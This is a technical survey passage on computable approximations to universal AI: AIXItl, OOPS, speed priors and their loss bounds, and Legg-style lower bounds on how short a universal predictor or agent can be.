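Hutter's first report on the subject, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, considers the most direct remedy, counting only environment programs within certain limits of length and time. The resulting agent is computable, but it still plans by working through every possible sequence of actions and observations. It is guaranteed to outperform other agents that plan by brute force in the same way. In chess, those other agents play very poorly with only a reasonable amount of time, so outperforming them means little.

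AIXItl therefore limits the candidate policies instead. In each cycle, it runs programs of at most l bits for at most t steps each. Each program outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the total reward the program would earn from then on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. A useless program could output an enormous rating, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their rating never exceeds their true expected reward under AIXI's prior, whatever the history.

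Such proofs can exist even though the expected reward is uncomputable, because a program can approach it from below. The program simulates environment programs one by one, keeps those that reproduce the history so far, and adds up the weighted rewards it would earn in them. If rewards are never negative, adding an environment never lowers the total, so a program that stops after a million steps and outputs its total does not overestimate its expected reward.

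Hutter gives the algorithm in full. The first two steps happen once, before the agent starts, and the others repeat in every cycle:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits, and keep each one that is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If it hasn't finished by then, set its rating to zero.
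4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest rating.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. With t = 1,000, this is again about a billion steps per action for l = 20, and about 10^33 for l = 100. The setup takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, which is normally far more, because a proof about a program has to include the program. If the proofs were only twice as long as a 100-bit program, the setup would take more than 10^64 steps.

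The theorem guarantees that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most l_P bits. But the theorem compares ratings, and a program's rating may be far below the reward it would earn. If one candidate would earn 60 and its highest justifiable rating is 60, while another would earn 90 but its highest justifiable rating is 10, AIXItl follows the first.

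Hutter discusses several kinds of good programs that AIXItl can miss. Some never overrate themselves, but no proof of this exists, or none as short as l_P bits. Others choose good actions but would take unreasonably long to justify them. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated program could choose well without any justification, but concedes that the justification might not translate into the numerical estimate that AIXItl requires. A third kind does well only when it can carry out its own plan. AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle, and a chess program that takes over mid-game may be unable to continue its predecessor's strategy.

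Hutter's accounts differ on whether AIXItl becomes AIXI as the limits grow. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) states that its behaviour converges to AIXI's, while in the 2003 account Hutter only expects this "in some sense". The more cautious wording looks right, because *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action. However, for any chosen margin ε, an agent whose expected reward is within ε of the best is limit computable. So as the limits grow, one should expect at most that AIXItl comes close to AIXI's expected reward, without necessarily taking the same actions.

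A computable version of AIXI does not need a length limit. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) describes UCAI, an agent that models its environment with programs of any length, written in a language in which every program halts. Longer programs have less weight, so the programs the agent has not yet examined can together change an action's expected reward by only a limited amount. Once the best action leads the next best by more than that, the agent can stop and act. An exact tie would keep it computing forever, so Katayama makes tiny random changes to the weights, which rule out accidental ties with probability 1.

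UCAI has no fixed limit on how long it takes to reach a decision, although Katayama suggests that it could act on its current estimates when a deadline arrives. The claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl needs some care, because the two agents search different sets of programs. Katayama describes AIXItl's limits as limits on models of the environment, but Hutter's algorithm applies them to candidate policies. A larger class of environment models therefore does not by itself show that UCAI would earn more reward.

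### How experience shortens the search

The exponent in Levin's bound is the solver's length in the language the search uses, so changing the language can shorten the search. In the 1980s, Solomonoff proposed giving shorter codes to pieces of programs that had helped solve earlier problems. If this reduced the code for a 100-bit solver to 20 bits, the search for a 1,000-step solution would take about a billion steps instead of 10^33.

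Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) applies the idea to a series of tasks. It permanently stores each successful program, which later programs can run or copy and edit. For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and the other half on fresh programs. If the earlier solution doesn't help, splitting the time this way at most doubles the search time.

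Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate all of them. Starting from scratch on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, in which it had to write n ones followed by n twos. It found a general recursive program for these in about a third of a day. Within another two to three days, it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks.

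That program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of the instructions used in the earlier solution, and the other seven solve the puzzle. The seven instructions alone would have had a code length of about 44 bits, while the whole program has a code length of about 33 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier tasks made the search about 1,000 times faster and saved several years of computing.

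The experiment shows that a search can reuse what it has found, but Schmidhuber also gave it considerable help. He supplied an instruction for moving a disk and raised the initial probability of several instructions that the puzzle needed. A language with only the seven essential instructions would have shortened the solution to about 20 bits. By Schmidhuber's estimate, OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without solving easier tasks first. OOPS also needs someone to choose a helpful order of tasks, and an environment that it can reset after each failed attempt.

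Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, a paper first released in 2025, derive a general formula for how much experience can help. They apply it to language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible chain h, and a probability of 2^(−ℓ) corresponds to a code of ℓ bits. If h has T(h) steps and leads to a correct answer, the search takes about 2^(ℓ(h)) × T(h) steps. Training on data D changes the code length to ℓ(h|D), so the search becomes faster by a factor of

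2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

The exponent is the information the data provide about the solution. A hint that supplies ten relevant bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster. If the prompt contains the entire solution, only the T(h) steps needed to carry it out remain.

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this formula follows by simple algebra from their definition of a random process's running time, which is the length of a chain divided by its probability. For example, if a program guesses the first k bits of an unknown n-bit key and then tries every possibility for the rest, each run is 2^k times shorter than a full search but succeeds 2^k times less often. By their definition, the running time is 2^n steps however many bits the program guesses. They also show that running one random chain after another to completion can take infinitely long on average. To avoid this, a search has to divide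 its time between chains or favour those that finish quickly, much as speed priors do.

Their more surprising result is that the complexity of the process generating the data limits the speed-up. Suppose that the training data and the new task are independent draws from the same process q. The data can then help only by revealing something about q, so the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q). If 30 bits describe the process completely, no amount of data can speed up the search by more than a factor of about a billion. Training can therefore help most when the process is complex. For human language, they assume Hilberg's law, which says that the information shared by past and future text keeps growing as a power of the amount of text. Their predictions about the value of more training data depend on that assumption.

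With enough computing power, a system can also score perfectly by brute force, without learning anything, if its training rewards correct answers and does not penalize time. Achille and Soatto call this the "savant" regime. If an untrained search takes L steps and the system has to finish in T steps, it needs about log₂(L/T) bits of relevant information. Reducing 10^33 steps to 10^9 takes about 80 bits. An agent that acquires these bits from experience has to store them in its state, so a limit on the starting program does not prevent it from becoming faster. Achille and Soatto's theorems apply only to tasks with a checker.

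### What a very short search program can match

The program for AIXItl consists of fixed code and the three numbers l, t and l_P. Hutter puts its length on the order of the logarithm of their product. One billion takes 30 bits to write, so a designer can raise l from 100 to one billion by adding about 23 bits. AIXItl is then far shorter than most of the programs it searches, and its rating is at least as high as that of any of them with a short enough proof. But it takes on the order of 2^1,000,000,000 × t steps to choose each action, while each of those programs takes at most t.

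A length limit that leaves room for a search program therefore rules out few solutions that the program could recognise. It mainly rules out fast ways of reaching them. Hutter's discussion of encrypted messages gives an example. In the RSA system, anyone who knows the two prime factors of the public key can decrypt a message quickly. A short program without the factors can still decrypt every message by first factoring the key, but for a 2,048-bit key this would take far too long to be practical. A designer who knows one factor can write it into the program, which makes the program about a thousand bits longer and the decryption almost immediate.

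A search program can match a longer program in this way only if it can recognise the right answer. In the earlier example of an agent with a table of a million coin flips, a search through all programs would eventually generate the correct table, along with every other table of that size, but before the first observation it has no grounds for choosing between them. An agent that starts with the correct table therefore does better at first. This is consistent with Hutter's theorem, because the ratings are relative to AIXI's prior, which does not favour the correct table until observations support it.

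Even when a check exists, the search may need more computation than any physical computer could provide. Schmidhuber considers a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the theoretical limit of about 10^51 operations per second per kilogram. It could perform about 10^83 operations in a minute. Finding a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps would take about 10^80 operations, which the computer could perform in less than a minute. A 300-bit program with the same running time would take about 10^110 operations, or more than 10^21 years. Bounded optimality penalizes late answers, so by that standard a longer program that acts in time would be better than such a search.

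## Charging for running time: speed priors

The Solomonoff prior weights programs by length and ignores how long they run, which makes it uncomputable. We can approximate the prior of a string x from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have printed x. But at any moment some short programs are still running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever print x. A single 20-bit program could still add about a millionth to the sum, which may be far more than everything else in it.

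Any predictor based on a computable prior must do badly on some computable data. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always writing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, relates this construction to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and proves that no computable predictor can compete with every other computable predictor on every sequence. Speed priors sacrifice accuracy on data that take a long time to compute.

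### Trading bits against time

Levin's *Kt cost* combines the length of a program with its running time. If a program p of ℓ(p) bits takes t(p, x) steps to print x, then

Kt cost = ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x).

Doubling a program's running time raises its Kt value by one, as much as adding one bit to its length. A 50-bit program that runs for 2^30 steps, about a billion, and a 70-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps both have a Kt value of 80. Levin search reaches a solver with Kt value k after about 2^k steps.

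Kt(x) is the smallest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among programs that output x. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because a limit on this sum also limits how long a program can run. One can try every program within a given limit, then raise the limit until x appears.

### Two speed priors

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) turned this trade-off into a prior. The motivation, which Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI*, is that if a deterministic machine with limited resources generates the data we observe, data that are hard to compute should be rare. Schmidhuber postulates that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

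The definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which is Levin search without the check on outputs. Phase i is the round with a budget of 2^i steps, so a program p gets 2^(i − ℓ(p)) of them. A program prints x in phase i exactly when its Kt cost is at most i. The speed prior is

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × S_i(x),

where S_i(x) adds up 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs that print x in phase i. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before and counts half as much.

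*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the longer report behind the 2002 paper, gives an equivalent procedure with coin tosses. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, it allows a universal machine 2^i steps of computation. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

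Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that each program contributes 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t(p, x) to Schmidhuber's prior, to within a factor of two. Length counts twice because a longer program has less weight within each phase and also finishes in a later phase. Their own variant counts it once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p))/t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

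Each term is 2 to the power of minus the Kt cost. The three priors can rank the same pair of programs differently:

| | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 120 bits | |
| Running time | 2^40 steps | 2^10 steps | |
| Weight in the Solomonoff prior | 2^(−100) | 2^(−120) | the short one, about a million times |
| Weight in Schmidhuber's prior | about 2^(−240) | about 2^(−250) | the short one, about 1,000 times |
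| Weight in the 2016 variant | 2^(−140) | 2^(−130) | the long one, about 1,000 times |

The longer program has 20 more bits than the shorter one but runs 2^30 times as fast. This speedup outweighs the extra length under the 2016 variant, but Schmidhuber's original speed prior would require a speedup of more than 2^40. Oddly, then, the original gives speed less weight relative to length than the variant does when comparing two programs. Under the Solomonoff prior, no speedup makes up for even one extra bit.

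### Why slow explanations lose

Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate. In the 2016 variant, all the data that no program can produce within a million steps together receive at most a millionth of the total probability. This is because every program p for such data runs for more than a million steps, so its weight is less than a millionth of 2^(−ℓ(p)), and the terms 2^(−ℓ(p)) add up to at most 1. Schmidhuber also applied his prior to the history of the universe. Under that prior, the chance that history continues from the current phase of FAST into the next is at most 50 percent.

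Under both priors, a longer but faster program can also come to outweigh a shorter one that explains the same data. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n³ steps to print the first n bits of a sequence, and a 120-bit program takes n steps. The shorter program starts with more weight, but its weight falls faster as n grows. The longer program overtakes it after 1,024 bits in the 2016 variant and after about a million in Schmidhuber's prior.

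If one program prints the first n bits within f(n) steps, and g grows faster than f, then the combined weight of all programs that need at least g(n) steps becomes negligible as n grows. But a program that is only ten times slower at every length keeps a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors with both properties.

### How many errors a speed prior makes

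We can predict the next bit by comparing the prior's value for the data followed by 0 with its value for the data followed by 1. Filan and colleagues proved the first general bound on how well this works. Their theorem covers any source μ whose probabilities are *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of any n-bit string, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

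At each step the predictor incurs a loss between 0 and 1. If a wrong guess costs 1 and a correct one costs nothing, the total loss is the number of errors. For the 2016 variant, the bound is

L_S − L_μ ≤ 2D + 2√(L_μ × D).

- L_S is the expected total loss over the first n bits when the predictor uses S_Kt.
- L_μ is the expected total loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities.
- D is the average of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)) over n-bit strings x from the source. It measures how much less probability the prior gives to the data than the source does.

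The theorem bounds D by a constant multiple of log n, where the constant depends on the source. The proof builds a decoder that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each n-bit string, each with length equal to its string's probability. The decoder reads its input as a binary fraction and prints the string whose segment contains it. A string x with probability μ(x) therefore has a program of about −log₂ μ(x) bits, plus the fixed length of the decoder. The decoder runs in polynomial time, so dividing the program's weight by its running time reduces the weight by at most a power of n, which adds at most a multiple of log n to D.

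Suppose that D is 100 after a million flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The ideal predictor always guesses heads and makes about 100,000 errors. By the bound, the speed prior makes at most about 6,500 more. The extra errors can grow about as fast as √(n log n), so their share of all guesses approaches zero.

The result is much stronger for deterministic sources, because the ideal predictor makes no errors and the bound reduces to 2D. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence within n² steps for every n, the 2016 variant makes at most about 1,440 errors over the first million bits. The bound for the Solomonoff prior is about 1,390, so penalizing running time adds only about 55. Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee on deterministic sequences, but it counts length twice, so its bound here is about 2,830. A second million bits adds fewer than three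 errors to either speed prior's bound.

These guarantees apply to forecasting data that the forecasts do not affect. An agent's actions change what it observes next, and a predictor that makes few errors on one history may still be wrong about what would have happened after a different action. The bounds therefore don't show that an agent using a speed prior would choose good actions. They also depend only on what programs print, how long they are and how long they run, so they don't show whether a program pursues a goal. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* discusses the separate hope that a sharp speed prior might rule out deceptive reasoning.

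### How long the priors take to compute

A program that computes either speed prior can be very short, since it only has to run the phases and add up weights. The difficulty is the number of phases.

In Schmidhuber's prior, the phases after phase k together contribute at most 2^(−k). Any n-bit string has a prior of at least about 2^(−2n), because a program can always contain the whole string and print it. About 2n phases are therefore enough for a good approximation. Running them takes on the order of 4^n steps, or about a trillion for a twenty-bit string, ignoring smaller factors.

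In the 2016 variant, the known bound on what remains after phase k is only about 2/k, because there could be very many programs slightly longer than k bits that just read their own code and print the answer. The method may then need about 2^n phases and around 2^(2^n) steps, a number with more than 300,000 digits when n is twenty bits.

| Computing time for n bits | Schmidhuber's prior | The 2016 variant |
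|---|---|---|
| Any data | at most exponential in n | at most doubly exponential in n |
| Data that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in n | at most exponential in a power of n |
| Polynomial time on all data | impossible | impossible |

The last row follows from the same construction used against computable predictors. If a speed prior were computable in polynomial time, then the sequence that always takes the bit with the lower predicted probability would be too. The loss bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence, but the predictor would be wrong at every step. Even an approximation to within a fixed small percentage would lead to the same contradiction. How far the true computing times lie below the upper bounds is an open question.

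The polynomial time for Schmidhuber's prior is less useful than it looks because, as in Levin search, a factor that grows exponentially with program length counts as a constant. If a program of ℓ bits prints the data in f(n) steps, the calculation takes on the order of 2^(2ℓ) × f(n) steps, apart from logarithmic factors, and comparing the two possible next bits takes longer still. For a 100-bit program, 2^(2ℓ) is about 10^60.

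Setting a fixed limit on resources takes less computation than applying a penalty for running time. Filan and colleagues describe a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which predicts in polynomial time but requires the designer to fix limits on the source's description length and running time in advance. The method may fail on a source that needs slightly more time than the limit allows. *From SLT to AIT* considers fixed limits on length, memory and running time, and its guarantee also requires that an efficient predictor exists within those limits. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* proposes a speed prior for quantum computers that is restricted to programs of one fixed length. This prior can be computed in finite time, but it isn't guaranteed to approach the full speed prior.

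### Noisy data since 2016

Filan and colleagues left open whether Schmidhuber's prior predicts random sources well. Their proof fails for these sources because program length counts twice in the prior. A program that prints a million fair coin flips almost always needs about a million bits, so the prior gives the sequence a weight near the square of its true probability. D may then grow in proportion to n, in which case the bound allows the predictor to be wrong every time. If the weights were exact squares, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten would get odds of 81 to 1 on heads instead of 9 to 1. Those odds would still be good enough for naming the likelier side, but not for betting.

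Filan and colleagues suspected that the bound fails for Schmidhuber's prior when the source is random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that the forecasts of their variant come to match the true probabilities at almost all steps, but it reported no comparable result for Schmidhuber's prior. The question still appears to be open, and later work has mostly studied other predictors for noisy data.

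Leshem constructs a computable predictor that competes with every *primitive recursive* predictor, meaning one that uses only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs always halt, so Leshem's predictor can list them all and combine their forecasts. It adds them one at a time and gives more weight to those that have done well. On some noisy sources whose probabilities change over time, its excess loss after N steps is at most of order √(N log N). But primitive recursive programs can take astronomically long to run, so the predictor is impractical.

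Cryptography may rule out a fast predictor for all efficiently generated data. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if such functions exist, no efficient predictor can be universal for ordinary data, even if it is allowed a constant rate of error. One-way functions make it possible to stretch a short secret key into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. Anyone with the key can compute the string quickly, so a speed prior would eventually learn it. But a fast predictor can't learn it, because its predictions would give a fast way to tell the string from coin flips. Schmidhuber's prior has the same limitation, because the key is part of the program and the factor 2^(2ℓ) grows exponentially with the key's length.

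Other results point in the opposite direction. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Hirahara and Nanashima developed strong learning algorithms on the assumption that one-way functions do not exist. They later showed that efficient universal prediction is possible if NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check, are also easy to solve on typical inputs. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira explain the method in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). It covers any randomised program of s bits that runs for at most t steps, and uses a prior that stops every program after a fixed time.

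The direct approach is to sample continuations that fit the whole history. This can take time exponential in the history's *computational depth*, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the history when the program must also be fast. The depth can be as large as s. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore cut the data into blocks. Programs may read the earlier blocks as input and have to output only the current block. Given the earlier blocks, a typical new block has a depth of only about log t, so the sampling takes polynomial time.

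This method needs far more data than Solomonoff's. Suppose the source is a 100-bit program that produces one bit at a time, and the forecasts should be within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90 percent of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is about 100,000 bits for the Solomonoff prior and about ten trillion for the efficient method. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem. Hirahara and Nanashima also construct, without any unproven assumption, an efficient predictor that performs as well as any other efficient one. If one-way functions exist, however, even the best efficient predictor fails on some sources.

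Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, avoid the obstacle by choosing an easier task. An unknown process generates a series of cases, and a fixed rule from a known class labels each one yes or no. The learner has to guess each label, but doesn't have to predict which case comes next. It draws sample series from a universal time-limited distribution, which is easy because it only has to run random programs. It doesn't need samples that match the past, which would be hard to choose if one-way functions exist. For any process that runs within a given polynomial time limit, the share of wrong guesses shrinks to zero, at a rate that depends on the length of the shortest fast program for the process. The learner also needs a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with the labelled examples, and its running time grows exponentially with the *VC dimension* of the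 class, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

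## What no short predictor can do

A predictor's length limits what it can learn, even with unlimited time and memory. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate must itself be at least about n bits long.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It must return a guess for every possible string of bits. It *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, although nobody needs to know when that point comes. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out.

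### A sequence that does the opposite

A predictor that guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last bit it saw is wrong about every bit of 101010…. It guesses 0 and the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1 and the second bit is 0, and the pattern repeats. A predictor that guesses 0 for the first two bits and then repeats the bit from two places back fails in the same way on 11001100….

The same method defeats any predictor p:

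1. Run p before any bits have appeared, and write the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on all the bits written so far, and write the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

For any predictor p, a program can generate the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of p's guess. The program needs only a copy of p and fixed instructions for running it and flipping its guesses. If the instructions take c bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p. The constant c is the same for every predictor.

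Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It never learns its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c. Therefore K(p) + c > n, or

K(p) > n − c.

If c were 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits would need more than 800 bits. This bound applies to the starting program, so it holds even if the predictor stores everything it observes.

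The same construction defeats computable priors, and Hilary Putnam used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for induction. Approximating the Solomonoff prior does not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that anyone who approximates the prior has to decide when to stop calculating and use the current estimate. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has an opposite sequence of its own.

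Random guessing helps only in part, as Legg notes, because each bit of the sequence can always be the one that the predictor is less likely to guess.

Each predictor's opposite sequence may be different, but Legg also constructs a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He uses a master predictor that counts the errors of all these shorter predictors and copies the guess of whichever has the fewest so far. The master predictor's opposite sequence adds an error to the current leader at every step. If some predictor stopped making errors, the others would eventually have more errors than it, so it would become the leader and its next guess would be wrong. Every one of them therefore makes infinitely many errors. The master predictor's program must include the number of valid predictors, which takes about n bits, so the sequence has a complexity of at most n plus a term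 of order log n.

### A predictor that nearly reaches the bound

Legg also shows that a predictor of n bits, plus a term of order log n, can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The obvious method is to run all programs of at most n bits and follow one whose output matches the data, but some programs write a few bits and then stall, and there is no general way to tell a stalled program from a slow one.

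Legg's predictor contains one extra number, h, which is how many of these programs go on writing forever. After k bits of data, it does the following:

1. Run all the programs in parallel until h of them have written at least k + 1 bits.
2. Keep those whose first k bits match the data.
3. Guess the next bit written by the first of these in a fixed order.

Step 1 always finishes, because h programs never stall. Suppose there are only three programs. One writes 0000…, one writes 0101…, and one writes 011 and then stalls, so h is 2. If the data begin with 01, the stalling program may be among the first two to write three bits, and the guess may be wrong. It never writes a fourth bit, so it can't cause another wrong guess. In general, once k is large enough, only the h endless programs get that far. By then all the different sequences they write have diverged, so only the correct one still matches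 the data.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000 this comes to about 1,021 bits, plus the fixed code. The predictor does not need a separate entry for each sequence it can learn, even though there may be astronomically many.

No short program can compute h, because such a program would give a predictor that violates the lower bound. Legg's proof shows that the predictor exists but does not give a way to build it for large n.

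### Simple predictors and complex sequences

A predictor that always guesses 0 takes only a few bits. Yet Legg shows that, for any level of complexity, it learns some sequence above that level. One example is a long string of coin flips followed by zeros forever. Any program for this sequence has to contain the flips, so adding flips can make the sequence as complex as one likes. The predictor gets about half of the flips wrong and makes no errors after that.

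There are 2^900 strings of 900 bits. If the instructions for printing one and then adding zeros forever take at most 100 bits, the predictor learns at least 2^900 sequences of complexity up to 1,000. But it never learns 1111…, which has a program of only a few bits.

This is consistent with the lower bound because that bound applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that fails on even one of these sequences, however rare, does not qualify. The theorem therefore implies little about how well a short predictor performs on typical data, or on average under a chosen distribution.

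Running time matters even more. Legg describes another short predictor which, after n bits of data, runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then checks the programs in a fixed order and predicts the next bit of the first one whose output matches the data. This predictor learns any sequence that some program writes out, provided that from some point on the program writes the nth bit within 2^n steps. The program can be of any length, because the search eventually reaches it.

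The predictor's own opposite sequence must therefore take longer than that to compute. Computing its next bit by the method above means repeating the whole search. After only ten bits, the search can take about four million steps, while the limit for the eleventh bit is about two thousand. Legg notes that a much faster-growing limit could replace 2^n. So when computing time is unlimited, the only sequences that require long predictors are those that are practically impossible to compute.

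In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard (2008) compares the limit of 2^n steps with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations. The limit passes that number at around n = 400. Hibbard concludes that Legg's short predictor could learn any sequence our universe can generate, but would need too much computing time to run in that universe.

### Limits on running time

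The result matters more in practice when the predictor's time is limited. The argument still works if the measure of complexity includes running time, as Legg notes, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. If an l-bit predictor takes t steps per guess, a program of about l + c bits can generate its opposite sequence in little more than t steps per bit. So for any predictor that runs on a laptop, a similar laptop can generate the opposite sequence.

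*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare policies with different amounts of time. In its task, the agent sees the description of a program followed by some padding and chooses between two actions. If that program would finish on the same input before a cutoff, the correct action is the opposite of the one it would choose. A policy that always finishes before the cutoff is wrong whenever it sees its own program with enough padding. A policy with somewhat more time can simulate the program and always choose correctly.

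The proof needs a length limit because longer programs take longer to simulate. With a limit, one amount of padding is enough for every allowed program. The theorem states that the faster policy's expected reward can be arbitrarily lower than the best, but how much lower depends on the size of the penalty. If the limit is 100 bits, a given program comes up about once in 2.5 × 10^30 trials, so the penalty for an error must be about 2.5 × 10^30 points to lower the average by one point.

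*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) adapts the construction to ask whether a policy should spend the same time on every input. Each input is one bit followed by a string of n bits. If the first bit is 0, the correct action is 0. If it is 1 and the string describes a program, the correct action is the opposite of what that program outputs on this input within n² steps, or 0 if the program has not finished by then.

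A policy that is always correct must take more than n² steps on the hard input that contains its own program, because if it finished within n² steps, the correct action would be the opposite of the one it chose. A policy whose running time is the same for all inputs of a given length must take that long on the easy inputs too. An adaptive policy can stop early on easy inputs. Because hard inputs are rare, it takes at most cn + 1 steps on average, where c here is the number of steps per bit needed to read an easy input. If c were 10 and n were 1,000, the adaptive policy would average about 10,000 steps, while the fixed-time policy would always take more than a million.

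The length limit ensures that the policy's own description fits in the input. The result also depends on requiring perfect performance. Hard inputs come up at most once in n² trials, so when n is 1,000, a policy that always chooses 0 would need almost no computation and be wrong at most once in a million trials.

Experiments give more direct evidence that extra computing time can make up for a smaller program. Rusch and colleagues trained a neural network that applies the same block of parameters repeatedly until its choice of action settles. On Boxoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it succeeded about twice as often as a network that had 16 times as many parameters but did not reuse them. Ghugare and colleagues also found that, on tasks longer than those in training, a network with repeated steps did better than networks with up to five times as many parameters.

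### An environment for each agent

Legg argues that the limits on predictors also apply to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give a direct construction, which they credit to Legg. The environment contains a copy of the agent's policy. In each cycle, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the action differs from the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The agent follows its policy, so it always gets 0, while an agent that always chose a different action would get 1 in every cycle.

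If a program can compute an agent's policy, a slightly longer program can compute an environment in which that policy does badly. Therefore, no computable deterministic agent can approach the best possible reward in every computable environment, even if it is allowed to keep making mistakes at an ever lower rate. By the same argument, an agent that eventually does well in every environment of complexity up to n must have a program of at least n bits, minus a constant.

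Orseau and Ring describe an environment that reads an agent's code and withholds all reward, so the agent cannot earn anything by acting differently. Here, by contrast, the reward depends only on the action. Lattimore and Hutter note that their proof does not rule out agents that randomise. Legg's argument about random guessing suggests that such agents would still fall short, because the environment could reward whichever of two actions is less likely. An agent that tossed a fair coin would then earn half the available reward.

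### Do such environments occur?

The objection that ordinary environments contain no copy of the agent is stronger for long, complicated predictors than for very simple ones. The weather does not depend on the program that forecasts it, and a natural process is extremely unlikely to reproduce a complicated predictor and reverse its guesses. But the sequence that reverses a very simple predictor's guesses can be a common pattern. For example, the predictor that repeats the last bit fails on any regular alternation, such as a record of day and night taken every twelve hours.

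Other agents are a more serious concern, because they may have a reason to defeat the agent and access to its program. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person determined to avoid prediction is unpredictable in principle, because they can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the avoider's calculation, which is itself about the predictor, so the more one side calculates, the more the other has to. For every predictor there is an avoider that defeats it, but it does not follow that a single avoider defeats every predictor.

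Hibbard turns this into a game between a predictor, which tries to match its opponent's next bit, and an evader, which tries to prevent a match. For any computable time limit, some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader that runs within the limit. The same holds with the roles reversed. In both cases the winner simulates all possible opponents, so it needs far more computing time than they do. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) propose measuring a player's intelligence by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow.

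Hibbard also ran the game with simple programs that used lookup tables to learn their opponent's behaviour. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually gained all the computing resources and kept them. The rule for resizing tables favours this outcome, so the experiments are weak evidence about contests in which winning brings no extra resources. Hibbard's examples of real contests of this kind include financial markets, warfare and politics.

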